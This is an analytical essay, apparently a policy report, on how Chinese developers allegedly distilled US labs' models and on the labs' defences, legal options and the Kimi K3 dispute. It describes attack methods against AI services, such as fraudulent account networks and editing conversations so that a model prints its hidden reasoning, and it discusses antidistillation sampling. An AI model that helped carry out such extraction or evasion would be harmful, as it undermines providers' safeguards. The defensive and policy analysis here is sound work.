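The American labs accused Chinese developers of taking answers, many of which the labs had sold them, usually without knowing who the customer was. Whether the labs took reasonable precautions depends on what they could have done to stop this, and on how much it would have burdened their other customers. In their September 2026 advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI recommended detecting suspicious prompts and accounts, subtly altering the answers that suspected distillers receive, and comparing evidence across companies. Labs can also check who their customers are and hide their models' reasoning.

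### Identity checks

In February 2026 Anthropic said it had tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, because people setting up fraudulent accounts exploited these routes most. Honest students, researchers and founders use the same routes, and some have no company records to show. Discussing misuse in general, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner told a Senate committee that AI companies have to balance preventing it against making their products easy to use (Toner, 2026).

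A lab could spare most customers by checking only heavy users, but a threshold low enough to catch the accounts in the campaigns that Anthropic described in February would also catch many ordinary customers. Those accounts averaged about 670 exchanges each, which a busy programmer could easily reach.

Resellers can also forge documents or pay real people to pass the checks, so the checks mainly make each account more expensive. If passing one cost $20, for example, 24,000 accounts would cost $480,000. That might put a small reseller out of business, but a large AI developer could pay it.

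### Detecting accounts that work together

Anthropic uses classifiers, programs that sort requests into types, to find prompts typical of distillation, such as those asking Claude to write out its reasoning. It uses separate tools to find groups of accounts that act together. OpenAI combines machine learning with human review to identify users who score its models' answers, try to extract reasoning or generate large amounts of synthetic data, according to Semafor's *OpenAI’s Brockman says distillation is a technical problem* (2026). The US agencies suggested two further warning signs: new accounts that immediately reach their usage limits, and subscriptions with more traffic than their price would suggest.

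Honest customers make many of the same requests as people trying to copy a model. A company testing its own chatbot may ask Claude to grade the chatbot's answers, and Interconnects points out that some prominent early research on reasoning models relied on Google's Gemini. The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes authorised from adversarial distillation, but the requests can look the same.

As in the search for hackers, even a detector that rarely makes mistakes will flag many honest customers. Suppose a lab has five million accounts and distillers control 5,000 of them. An automatic detector catches 90% of the distillers' accounts and wrongly flags 0.5% of the others. A slower second check confirms 95% of the distillers' accounts it examines and clears 98% of the honest ones.

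| | Distillers' accounts | Honest accounts | Share belonging to distillers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All accounts | 5,000 | 4,995,000 | 0.1% |
| Flagged by the detector | 4,500 | 24,975 | 15% |
| Still suspected after the second check | 4,275 | About 500 | 90% |

If the lab banned every account the detector flagged, about five in six bans would fall on honest customers. The second check reduces that to about one in ten. Anthropic uses a similar design against people who try to trick Claude into giving harmful answers. A classifier that takes little compute screens every exchange and passes anything suspicious to a more accurate one, so more false alarms are acceptable at the first stage. If people did the second check instead, at 15 minutes per account, reviewing the flagged accounts in this example would take about 7,400 hours, or roughly four years of work for one person.

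The lab would still have missed 725 of the distillers' accounts. Alibaba's accounts averaged up to about 860 exchanges each on their busiest day. At that rate, 725 accounts could collect more than 600,000 a day. Bans can slow a large distiller down, but the lab also needs to make each exchange less useful for training.

### Hiding the reasoning

A model's reasoning is especially useful to someone copying the model because it shows how to solve a problem as well as the answer. OpenAI tested this by training student models on programming and defensive security tasks. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that students trained on exact reasoning traces did better than those trained on summaries. OpenAI and Anthropic have both shown customers summaries instead of full traces.

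Hiding a model's reasoning is harder than it sounds because the model often needs its earlier reasoning to continue a long task. Customers' software therefore sends back to Claude what Anthropic calls "thinking blocks", which are coded references to that reasoning. Distillers could get Claude to print the reasoning inside a block by editing the conversation before it.

Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* describes the company's response. The interface now checks that each block comes back with exactly the messages, instructions and tools that preceded it. If anything has changed, the request fails, unless the customer has chosen to have Claude continue without the block. On several newer models, only the account that created a block, or a linked account, can use it, so distillers can't simply move saved conversations to new accounts when Anthropic bans the old ones.

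Anthropic introduced the check in stages. On Claude Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5, it covers only accounts created on or after August 31, 2026, because Anthropic saw the most abuse from new accounts. On Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, it covers every API account. Exempting older accounts spared established customers some disruption but also gave resellers a reason to keep or buy old accounts.

On October 12, Anthropic reported early evidence that new methods had reduced the amount of data distillers harvested by around 90 to 99 percent (Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026)). A Reuters report in Deccan Chronicle, *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), quotes the company as saying more specifically that "the number of reasoning tokens extracted by distillers" had fallen by a factor of 10 to 100. The reduction may therefore apply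 only to hidden reasoning, and distillers may still be collecting Claude's visible answers. Anthropic also can't measure the data taken by distillers it hasn't found.

Cutting the number of exchanges by 99% might still leave enough to be useful. Of the 151 million exchanges that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba, about 1.5 million would remain, nearly twice the number of examples in the main fine-tuning of DeepSeek's R1.

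OpenAI announced similar defences on November 20 in *Combatting adversarial distillation*. If a customer edits an earlier message, the interface drops the reasoning that followed it. Classifiers also scan the instructions that a model sends to outside tools, in case the model has copied its reasoning into them. In OpenAI's tests, attempts to extract reasoning from earlier prompts succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra. At those rates, an attacker would need about two attempts per success against the older model and about 500 against the newer one. That is a large improvement, though real distillers will look for methods that OpenAI didn't test.

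These protections make extra work for honest developers. Many programs summarise the older part of a long conversation to save space, or change the available tools partway through, and Anthropic says such programs may need adjustment. Continuing without the reasoning blocks avoids errors but can use many more tokens. Anthropic's technical documentation explains that a developer who deletes a password from a conversation must also delete all of Claude's reasoning after the password first appeared.

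O'Shei objects that customers pay for reasoning tokens and need to read them. When a model works on its own for hours, its reasoning often shows the first sign that something is going wrong. Showing customers only a summary therefore has a serious drawback, because they may notice a dangerous mistake too late. A lab could reduce this risk by showing full reasoning to customers whose identity it has checked thoroughly, although some of them might resell the reasoning.

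### Giving suspected copiers worse answers

The agencies' advice to alter answers subtly is the most questionable of their three recommendations. One way to do it is antidistillation sampling. A model normally chooses each word $w$ according to a probability $p(w)$. This method also estimates how much learning from each word would harm a student model, $h(w)$, using another model to stand in for the student. It then changes the probabilities to

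$$\tilde p(w) \propto p(w)^{1/T}\, e^{\lambda h(w)}$$

where $T$ is the temperature and $\lambda$ sets how strongly the method favours harmful words. Suppose that at $T=1$ the model would choose between two words with probabilities of 60% and 40%. If $\lambda h$ is higher by 1 for the less likely word, the probabilities become 36% and 64%.

*What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) examined this method on school-level mathematics problems. The method could reduce the student's accuracy by about 40%, but doing so also reduced the teacher's by 20%. Few customers would pay for answers that much worse, so a lab could realistically use this version only on accounts it already suspected.

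A copier can also repair much of the damage. The altered answers often contained repetitive passages, and deleting these before training raised the student's accuracy significantly without any further questions to the teacher. Earlier tests of such defences mostly assumed that a copier would ask each question once and train on whatever came back, but a real copier can ask again and keep the best answers. The agencies weakened the case for their own recommendation by writing that Chinese companies have sophisticated quality checks to detect defensive countermeasures.

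Secretly giving worse answers is also unfair to customers the lab suspects by mistake. A banned customer knows and can appeal, but a researcher who receives subtly wrong answers may publish them. In June 2026 Anthropic announced that it would limit the use of Claude Fable 5 to develop competing models, without telling the users affected. It estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic (Willison, 2026). After researchers objected that hidden changes could corrupt their evaluations, Anthropic apologised and said it would visibly switch the affected requests to an older model. A distiller can learn from visible measures that the lab has noticed, but that seems better than deceiving honest customers.

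### Sharing warnings, and the antitrust problem

Distillers spread their requests over several companies and switch automatically when one blocks them, according to the agencies. Each company may see only a few harmless-looking requests from an account, but comparing records would show the same operators at several companies. Anthropic says it shares technical indicators with other labs, cloud providers and the authorities. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are also working together against distillation, according to Built In's *America’s Biggest AI Players Are Teaming Up to Block Chinese Model Theft*.

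Such cooperation worries lawyers because American antitrust law forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrict trade. Exchanging the internet addresses of fraudulent accounts is unlikely to break that law, but sharing prices or agreeing on which customers to refuse would be riskier. The labs forbid customers to build competing models with their outputs, so a list of suspected distillers could easily include legitimate start-ups whose failure would benefit the labs. A start-up listed by mistake could lose access to all the leading models at once.

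In April 2026 a House committee voted 43–0 for the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which would create a voluntary channel for labs to share information with the Commerce Department. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, pointed out in *AI Distillation Attacks* that the bill did not address the antitrust and privacy problems that might stop labs from cooperating. IAPS wanted the government to investigate these problems before proposing any solution, and to make sure the solution preserved competition. That order is sensible because a broad antitrust exemption would be hard to reverse.

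The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 limits companies' liability for sharing information about cyber threats and gives them some protection against antitrust suits. Before sharing, companies must remove personal information unrelated to the threat. But the law's definition of a threat excludes conduct that only violates consumer terms of service. Evidence about stolen API keys would probably qualify, but evidence that a paying customer had trained a rival model might not.

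Companies also can't count on the law remaining in force. Congress let it lapse for several weeks in autumn 2025 and then revived it only until the end of January 2026. Its status in December 2026 is unclear.

### Were the labs too slow?

Much of the evidence for calling the labs careless is public, though no prominent critic seems to have made the full case. Just Security, an online journal, reports that in 2024 Microsoft researchers saw people allegedly linked to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's interface. OpenAI made its suspicions public in January 2025. Yet in February 2026 Anthropic was still describing large networks of fraudulent accounts, and the largest campaign it has reported came that summer.

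Anthropic's handling of hidden reasoning is the best example of delay. In February it reported that Moonshot had tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning traces. Its new check came months later and at first covered only accounts created on or after August 31, even though Anthropic calls the editing trick common and publicly documented. The newsletter weijinresearch reports that Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, had also notified OpenAI and Anthropic of a weakness that exposed hidden reasoning. The newsletter asks how much priority the labs give safety when it conflicts with product design and business models.

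The labs may also have earned money from the traffic. At 10,000 tokens per exchange and $15 per million tokens, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would have cost about $23 million. Anthropic probably received much less, because resellers used stolen cards, free credits and shared subscriptions. It may have lost money on some accounts. There is no public evidence that any lab tolerated distillers for the revenue.

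In the labs' defence, any customer who can read an answer can save it and train on it, so a lab can't sell useful answers and rule out copying altogether. Bans alone don't stop copying either, as Alibaba showed by quickly moving to a second pool of accounts. OpenAI bans thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week for distillation, according to DoNews' machine-written brief *OpenAI发布对抗性蒸馏防御措施，推理链提取成功率大幅下降* (2026). Stricter sign-up checks would have burdened researchers and small firms, and resellers already knew how to get round many such checks.

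These replies excuse the labs for failing to stop distillation completely, but they don't fully explain why the better defences came so late. If technical changes reduced the extraction of reasoning by 90% or more within months, the labs could probably have prevented much of it earlier. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told reporters in July that solving distillation was "ultimately" a technical question, even as OpenAI and Anthropic were pressing the government to act. But changes that break customers' software take time to prepare, and the labs may have needed to see the large campaigns before they knew which changes would work.

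How much the delay matters depends on whom the copying harms. If distillation only reduces a lab's sales, the lab can protect its business as loosely as it likes. But Anthropic says that distilled models can help people carry out cyberattacks and develop weapons. If it believes that, it owes the public more care than it owes its shareholders. On the public evidence, the labs deserve some criticism for acting slowly once they knew how distillers were extracting the reasoning. They deserve much less for the campaigns themselves, which the distillers and resellers planned to get around whatever defences they met.

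### Cloud hosts, resellers and payment companies

A lab often shares control of access with a cloud company. Amazon, Google and Microsoft offer Claude to their customers, and Anthropic found that networks of fraudulent accounts used third-party clouds as well as its own interface. The cloud company may hold the billing records and know more about the customer than the lab does. It is reasonable to expect the cloud company to verify customers as carefully as the lab would, and to act when the lab reports a suspicious account. Anthropic has already extended its check on edited conversations to Claude accounts on all three companies' platforms.

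Lawful aggregators, which offer many companies' models through one interface, have a similar responsibility. The agencies say some automatically hide information about their users. This protects privacy, but it also prevents a lab from telling whether 100,000 requests came from one customer or from 100,000. An aggregator could solve much of this problem by giving each customer a permanent random number and attaching it to their requests. The lab could then spot unusual volume without learning anyone's name, and ask the aggregator to investigate.

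The resellers in the fraudulent networks are much more to blame, since they make their money by evading the labs' rules. IAPS notes that their revenue rises with the volume of requests, so they have an incentive to accept distillers. Appeals to responsibility are unlikely to work on them. The House bill would have the Commerce Department identify companies that run networks of fraudulent accounts, as a first step towards trade restrictions. Restrictions would hurt a reseller that needs American suppliers, but one operating through a shell company could start again under another name.

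Payment companies could help in a narrower way. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods, and resellers used stolen cards, so a card network might notice the same group of cards paying for accounts at several labs. In their recommendation on sharing evidence, the agencies name model providers, clouds and aggregators but not payment companies, which seems an oversight. It would be fair to expect card companies to report patterns of fraud, but not to decide who may use an AI model, because they can't see whether a customer is distilling.

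### Would common standards bind anyone?

The main argument for common minimum standards is that a distiller that meets strong protection at one company can try another, as Zhipu did when it failed to extract cyber abilities from Anthropic's Fable. In its first memo, from March 2026, IAPS proposed that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, explore a framework covering access controls, monitoring, prevention and response. IAPS expected the framework to help smaller model providers, cloud companies and aggregators most, because many of them lack the expertise to design their own defences.

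In October, Representatives Pat Harrigan, a Republican, and George Whitesides, a Democrat, proposed something similar in the AI Cyber Defense Act (Johnson, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*). The bill would have NIST develop standards for preventing distillation attacks by entities from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. NIST would first have to define such an attack and distinguish it from the ordinary sharing that open models depend on. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before its term ends in early January 2027, someone will have to reintroduce it.

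Neither proposal would bind anyone as it stands. The bill makes the standards voluntary, and IAPS calls for "minimum standards" without saying who would enforce them. NIST writes standards but doesn't punish companies that ignore them. Voluntary standards could still have some effect if labs required their cloud partners to follow them, or if government agencies bought models only from companies that did. But distillers are most likely to turn to the companies with the weakest defences, and those companies may have the least reason to adopt the standards.

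A binding rule could apply only to the most capable models and the companies that sell access to them, which would spare most small firms. It would have to specify what counts as adequate protection. Libon and colleagues recommend stating how many questions the copier can ask, how many different prompts the copier has, and what the interface allows. Otherwise a company could pass a test against a copier who never cleans the data or repeats a question, and regulators might wrongly believe its model was protected.

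## Whether the copiers broke the law

A lab that can't keep distillers out can still sue them, and the government can prosecute them if they committed a crime. Suppose a foreign company opens thousands of accounts under false names, collects millions of answers from an American lab's hosted model, and trains a rival model on them. No American court seems to have decided such a case. Lee (2026) writes in *The Law of Knowledge Distillation* that the legal stakes depend on how the copier got access to the model. This company has almost certainly broken a contract and may have committed computer fraud. A copyright claim would probably fail, and lawyers disagree about whether the company has taken a trade secret.

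### Contract and copyright

The major providers' terms forbid customers from using a model's answers to train competing models, and American courts have enforced similar restrictions. *When Does Distilling GPT Become Theft?*, from the newsletter Legal Layer, cites *Bowers v. Baystate*, in which a court upheld a contractual ban on reverse engineering (studying a product to work out how it was made). If the lab could prove who was behind the accounts, it would probably win a contract claim.

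That proof may be hard to get, because a contract binds only the parties to it. A company that goes through a reseller may never have accepted the lab's terms. One that buys transcripts of other people's exchanges, as SenseTime allegedly did, has no contract with the lab at all. Monash Lens' *AI distillation and the law* adds that the lab would have to measure the harm. As with Meta's licence, a judgment would be hard to enforce abroad, so it would achieve little unless the company had property in the United States. Breach of contract is also not in itself a crime, so the lab can't simply refer the breach to prosecutors.

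Copyright gives the lab even less protection. American law requires a human author, as a court confirmed in *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, and a model's answer usually has none. A customer who put enough creative work into an answer might own part of it, but that wouldn't help the lab. According to Legal Layer, OpenAI's terms assign the rights in the answers to the customer, so OpenAI would be suing a customer for copying text whose rights it had already assigned to them. Copyright also doesn't cover methods, however much they cost to develop, and a student model mostly learns methods of solving problems.

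### Trade secrets and *Compulife*

A trade secret is information that is valuable because others don't know it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. To win a lawsuit, the owner must also show that someone obtained or used it wrongly, for example through bribery or misrepresentation. Federal law expressly permits reverse engineering. A model's weights easily qualify, but the lab sells the model's answers to anyone with an account. *You wouldn't steal a car or clone Claude* calls it "a bit of a stretch" to treat something as confidential when thousands of users can see it.

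The best precedent for the labs is *Compulife Software Inc. v. Moses Newman* (2020), a dispute over life insurance quotes. Compulife kept an encrypted database of insurers' rates and ran a public website where anyone could ask for as many quotes as they liked. Its competitors hired a hacker to collect quotes with a bot, then used those quotes on their own websites. The Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama, ruled that someone who takes enough public quotes may have taken the secret database behind them. It added that it may be improper to use a bot to collect more quotes than any human could.

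Compulife won the second trial, where the judge found that the competitors had taken between 3 million and 43.5 million quotes. Judge Brasher (2024) upheld an award of about $184,000 in compensation and $368,000 in punitive damages in *Compulife Software, Inc. v. Newman*. Sokhansanj, who thinks the case doesn't cover distillation, understates the precedent by saying that the court allowed the claim to proceed.

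Sarah Tishler, a lawyer who handles trade secret cases, argues in Beck Reed Riden's *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context* that a court could easily apply the same reasoning to distillation. The labs have a better case than Compulife in one respect. Compulife's public website had no user agreement when the bot visited it, according to the law firm Proskauer (2024). Legal Layer argues that customers who accept a ban on distillation and use false accounts to hide their identity lose the right to reverse engineer. Critics reply that this would let companies use their terms of service to cancel an exception that Congress wrote into the law.

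The comparison has serious weaknesses, though. Compulife's database consisted of rates, so a competitor with enough quotes could rebuild much of it. Claude's weights can't be rebuilt from its answers, however many are collected, and the student model ends up with different weights. Compulife's competitors never argued that they had reverse engineered the database, so the court didn't decide whether reverse engineering would have excused them. The ruling is also contested. McCarthy (2020), in *A Closer Look at a Troubling Anti-Scraping Ruling from Spring*, called it the first appeals decision in more than five years to expand liability for automated data collection. Courts in California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, don't have to follow it.

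The court's comparison with what a human could collect also fits AI models poorly, because labs sell API access so that customers' software can send requests automatically. A person who sent Claude one prompt a minute for eight hours a day would need about 91 years to reach the 16 million exchanges in Anthropic's February accusation, but a large business might send millions for ordinary reasons. The false accounts are better evidence of wrongdoing than the volume, though lying to obtain an answer doesn't make the answer secret.

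The labs have a much better claim over hidden reasoning. In July 2026 Sokhansanj wrote that the case would be different if distillers could get full nonpublic reasoning, but that there was no evidence of this. Anthropic and OpenAI reported such extraction in September. If they are right, the labs now have the stronger position on this point under his test. A defendant would answer that the labs hadn't made reasonable efforts to keep the reasoning secret. The Eleventh Circuit didn't require perfect protection, but Anthropic was slow to close a publicly documented weakness, which could hurt its case.

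A lab would also struggle to prove what the copier did with the answers. Wrongly acquiring a secret is enough for liability, but compensation may depend on how the copier used it. Tishler expects some defendants to say they used the answers only to check their own models. Chen and Du (2026), in *Poster*, tried to distinguish distilled models from independent ones. They trained some small models on a teacher model's reasoning and others only on reference answers, then measured how well a suspect model predicted the teacher's reasoning compared with both groups. Their test identified every distilled model at a false-alarm rate of 2%. If investigators tested six innocent companies at that rate, they would have an 11% chance of wrongly accusing at least one. Real developers also mix data from many sources, which could make distillation much harder to detect than in this small preliminary experiment.

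### Computer fraud and evading a ban

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation, or to obtain information there that one's authorisation doesn't cover. The leading case on its limits involved Nathan Van Buren, a Georgia police sergeant who searched a licence-plate database for money. He had a valid login, but his department allowed searches only for police work. In June 2021 the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that he hadn't violated the Act. The Congressional Research Service's *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) explains that the majority asked whether the "gates" to the information were up or down for that user, and ignored the user's motive.

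A customer who trains a rival model on Claude's answers is in much the same position as Van Buren, because Anthropic let the customer obtain the answers but not use them that way. The law is less clear on customers who sign up under a false name. ABA Journal's *Supreme Court takes a byte out of computer crime law* suggests that the Van Buren ruling should interest anyone who has lied on a dating website, and a court might treat a false name on an AI account as a similar breach of terms. A prosecutor would have a stronger argument if the false name got the customer past a real identity check.

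Returning after a ban is more serious, because the customer is evading the lab's decision to cut off access. Sokhansanj cites *United States v. Cuomo*, in which an appeals court upheld convictions of people who entered others' credentials on a public state website to get protected records. Distillers who use stolen API keys do something similar. But when a lab bans an anonymous account, it hasn't necessarily told the company behind the account to stop using the service.

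The lab could send that company a letter forbidding all further access. *Van Buren* left open whether written limits can make access unauthorized or only technical ones can. *The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act After Van Buren* argues that such a letter should have the same legal force as a password. Even if courts disagreed, the letter would make it harder for the company to claim it thought it had permission, so a lab that is confident it has identified the right company has good reason to send one.

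Copiers may also have committed wire fraud, which the Congressional Research Service says can cover using the internet to deprive someone of money or property through deceit. Distillers who pay with stolen cards or use false names to collect free credits seem to fit that description. A company that paid full price under a false name is a harder case, because a prosecutor would have to show that it had cheated the lab out of property.

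The strength of each claim therefore depends on what the copier did. The ratings below are rough and assume that the lab has identified the company and can bring it to court.

| What the company did | Contract | Trade secret | Computer fraud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained a rival model on answers from an honest account | Strong | Weak | Weak |
| Opened accounts under false names | Strong | Weak for ordinary answers | Uncertain |
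| Opened new accounts after a ban | Strong | Weak for ordinary answers | Fairly strong |
| Used stolen API keys | Uncertain, as it may never have accepted the terms | Weak for ordinary answers | Strong |
| Tricked the model into revealing hidden reasoning | Strong | Fairly strong | Uncertain |
| Bought other people's transcripts | Weak | Possible for hidden reasoning, if it had reason to know how the seller got it | Weak |

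### Is it theft or fraud?

Sokhansanj concludes that distillation isn't theft, although the methods used to get around access controls may be unlawful. If every breach of a provider's terms counted as theft, he argues, the word would have no limit. He thinks the government should help the labs build computer fraud cases, but he opposes giving them new rights over their models' answers. Such rights could stop legitimate open models from competing and leave fewer companies in control of AI.

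On the other side, Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* describes the campaigns as "industrial-scale theft". The labs spent billions of dollars on abilities that a rival can partly copy for much less, and Legal Layer argues that a model's learned behaviour is itself the secret. Calling the copying theft captures the commercial harm better than a list of false names does. But American law doesn't generally forbid a company from benefiting from a competitor's investment, and even Just Security considers computer fraud charges a more direct fit than trade secret charges. Sokhansanj's distinction is therefore better for ordinary answers, though extracting hidden reasoning may deserve to be called theft.

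### The charge of hypocrisy

The labs trained their models on other people's work, often without permission. In December 2025 the journalist John Carreyrou and other writers sued six AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI, for what they called a "deliberate act of theft" of their books (Bloomberg Government, *OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI Hit With Copyright Suit from Writers*, 2025). Musk has accused Anthropic of stealing training data.

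American labs also distil one another's models, as Musk acknowledged in court. He had an obvious interest in making the practice sound normal.

The charge that AI labs infringed copyright themselves has little effect on their legal claims against the copiers. An author whose copyright a lab infringed can sue the lab, but the infringement doesn't entitle another company to use stolen payment cards or break its own contract. The charge does make a copyright claim by the labs more awkward, because they defend their training on books as fair use, an exception to copyright. Judges accepted that defence in cases against Anthropic and Meta in 2025, while another judge rejected it for a legal research tool trained on a competitor's material.

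The charge of inconsistency is stronger as an ethical argument than as a legal one. A lab can't consistently describe its own unlicensed learning from authors as legitimate and a rival's learning from its model as theft. It can still object to false identities and stolen payment details. But Anthropic's record on acquiring data is poor. The judge who approved its training on books also ruled that fair use didn't cover the pirated copies it had kept in its library, and the company agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion to settle the case.

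Just Security replies that authors can hold American labs responsible in American courts, and that the government has a national security interest in stopping distillation regardless of how the labs behaved. Both points are fair and support government action against dangerous copying, but they don't make the labs' commercial complaint more sympathetic.

### Why there are so few cases

As of early December 2026, no leading lab seems to have sued anyone over distillation, and American prosecutors don't seem to have charged anyone for it. OpenEvidence, a smaller company, brought trade secret and contract claims against the Canadian firm Pathway Medical in February 2025 for allegedly extracting data from OpenEvidence's AI (Patently-O's *OpenEvidence v. Pathway* (2025)). Sokhansanj mentions a trade secret suit over jailbreaking that the parties settled before the court reached the merits.

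The US government has mostly relied on publicity and diplomacy. It named six companies in September. It also sent Beijing a formal protest in the spring, and the Chinese embassy then called the accusations "pure slander", Lawfare reported. Congress has also considered sanctions.

The simplest explanation is that the main suspects are in China, where American prosecutors can't arrest them. Prosecutors could convict Linwei Ding, the former Google engineer, because they could bring him before a California court. The Justice Department has likewise charged a Chinese national and two US citizens with conspiring to smuggle AI technology.

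A civil suit would have other drawbacks for a lab. The defendant could demand evidence about how the lab detects distillers, and perhaps about whether it distils its competitors' models. If the lab lost, the ruling would establish that some of the copying was lawful. Cases are also slow. Compulife's suit began in 2016 and was still on appeal in 2024, whereas a lab may replace its best model within months.

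Just Security concludes that distillers face almost no legal or commercial consequences, so the pressure falls on people whom American courts and officials can reach. Benjamin Jensen, of the think tank CSIS, has proposed making it a crime to intentionally distil a model in breach of its terms. Such a law would be easier to enforce against a graduate student in Boston than against Moonshot. American start-ups that build on Chinese open-weight models could also face trade secret claims if they knew, or had reason to know, that a model contained stolen secrets. Now that the government has publicly named six developers, those start-ups may find it harder to claim they didn't know.

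A lab in San Francisco isn't more to blame for what a distiller in China did just because the lab is easier to sue.

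## Kimi K3 and the responsibility of the Chinese state

American courts can do little to a company in China, so much of the argument over distillation takes place between governments. In July 2026 the White House accused the Beijing company Moonshot AI of building its new model, Kimi K3, with material copied from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. The US Treasury Secretary threatened sanctions, and the Chinese government warned that it would respond. Nobody has publicly shown that Chinese officials ordered any copying, so it is hard to say how far China's government is responsible.

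### The accusation against Moonshot

Moonshot released K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion weights, in mid-July. *Kimi K3火了，月之暗面回应争议* (李, 2026) reports that it was the first open-weight model to lead Frontend Code Arena, a ranking of how well models build web pages. Within 48 hours, demand had nearly reached the limits of Moonshot's computers, so the company stopped taking new subscribers.

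On July 22 Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, wrote on X that Moonshot had developed a special platform for distilling American models on a large scale (The News International, *US accuses China's Moonshot AI of distilling Anthropic Fable*, 2026). He also accused the company of obtaining restricted Nvidia chips abroad. *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* (Chow, 2026) notes that Kratsios presented no evidence that Fable's answers had been used to train K3. A few hours later Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened to respond to Chinese distillation with sanctions and additions to the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations to which exports need a licence.

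On July 21, before Kratsios's post, Huang Zhenxin, who runs Moonshot's enterprise business, rejected a rumour that K3 was a distilled copy of existing models and credited its gains to an original design. After the post, a Moonshot employee, Randy Xian, pointed out that Fable had become public on July 1, only two weeks before K3. He joked that Moonshot must have built a whole new model "in JUST 15 DAYS" (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*).

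Xian's dates rule out less than he implied. Anthropic later attributed over 23 million exchanges with Claude between May and July to Moonshot, or about 250,000 a day. At that rate, Moonshot could have collected 3.5 million in two weeks. If each were 10,000 tokens long, they would total 35 billion tokens, less than 0.2% of the 20 trillion Huang mentioned when describing how efficiently Moonshot uses training data. Fable therefore can't have supplied much of K3's pretraining data. But 3.5 million exchanges is more than four times the number of examples in the main fine-tuning of DeepSeek's R1. Two weeks was therefore enough time to gather material for a late round of fine-tuning, if Moonshot trained on it almost immediately. Moonshot could also have used answers from older Claude models.

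Huang's reply has a similar gap, because a company can design a model itself and still fine-tune it on someone else's answers. He was more convincing about where most of K3's ability came from. Dean Ball, who works on strategy at OpenAI and criticised K3 for undermining the profits of leading labs, accepted that distillation could not explain its performance. OpenAI has accused Chinese companies of distillation, so Ball had little reason to concede this unless he believed it.

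Kratsios's specific claim about Fable remains unproven. Anthropic's September report better supports a broader claim, that Moonshot took a great many answers from Claude, but it came out seven weeks after his accusation.

### The Chinese argument

On July 27 China's Ministry of Commerce called the accusations and threats "typical acts of AI hegemony" (Global Times, *China slams US’ planned probe, sanctions against Chinese AI firms*, 2026). Like Xian, it pointed to the short time between the Chinese and American models' releases. It also cited nearly 200 American start-ups that had asked their government not to cut off access to Chinese open models, and promised "all necessary measures" if the United States harmed China's interests (China Daily, *US warned over AI sanctions threat*, 2026). In September the ministry added that some American companies had disclosed distilling Chinese models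 (Xinhua, *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms*, 2026).

*美政客炒作Kimi K3蒸馏Fable很外行* (2026), a commentary in China's official Science and Technology Daily (科技日报), argued that nobody gets top marks by copying homework. It said that US officials routinely present their country as a victim of theft before they impose sanctions. It contrasted Moonshot, which had published K3's technical details, with OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models it called nearly a black box. The published details help outsiders check Moonshot's claims about K3's design, but they don't show where all the training data came from.

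A research centre at Fudan University in Shanghai made the fullest case in May, before K3 came out. *America's "Adversarial Distillation" Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) notes that Western researchers built well-known models such as Alpaca and Vicuna on text from OpenAI's models, and argues that Americans call it theft when Chinese companies do the same. In its account, the reason for the change is money. A leading American lab may spend billions of dollars on one training run, and that spending becomes a burden rather than an advantage if a rival can get similar abilities cheaply. The labs therefore want the government to protect their investment, and the government benefits from the claim that Chinese progress is really American.

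The centre's best example is Composer 2, a coding model from the American company Anysphere. The company promoted the model with a report on how it was trained, and did not admit to starting from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 until outsiders found that name in the software. The comparison is a fair complaint about credit but a weaker defence of distillation, because Moonshot had published K2.5's weights for others to build on, while Anthropic forbids customers to train rival models on Claude's answers and doesn't sell to China. The Fudan centre says little about false accounts, the part of the American case that is hardest to excuse.

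It also warned that countries can use security as a bargaining chip to shut out competitors, and that one country should not draw the "security red lines" for everyone. American officials do mix security and commercial competition. According to Lyngaas in *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out ‘industrial-scale’ theft*, the September advisory alleged that Chinese firms wanted to save money and reach the market sooner, which is mainly a commercial complaint. A commercial motive doesn't make a copied model less dangerous, but it suggests that the companies had their own reasons to copy and needed no order from Beijing.

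### When a company's act becomes a state's

Under international law, a state is responsible for an act only if the act counts as its own and breaks an obligation it owes. The usual guide is the Articles on State Responsibility, which the UN's International Law Commission completed in 2001. Courts and governments accept most of the Articles as a statement of the law, although they are not a treaty.

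A state is most clearly responsible for the acts of its own organs, such as a ministry or an army. The hackers who used Claude Code in 2025 would fit this description if they were Chinese intelligence officers. Moonshot is a company, and even a wholly state-owned company is not normally an organ of the state. The Articles on State Responsibility make an exception for companies that exercise public powers under the law, such as a private firm that runs a prison, but training a chatbot is not a public power.

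A private company's act also counts as the state's if the company acted on the state's instructions, or under its direction or control. The International Court of Justice interpreted this rule narrowly in 1986, in Nicaragua's case against the United States. The court found that the United States had financed, trained and equipped the contra rebels, but did not hold it responsible for all of the rebels' abuses, because nobody had proved that it controlled the particular operations in which they happened.

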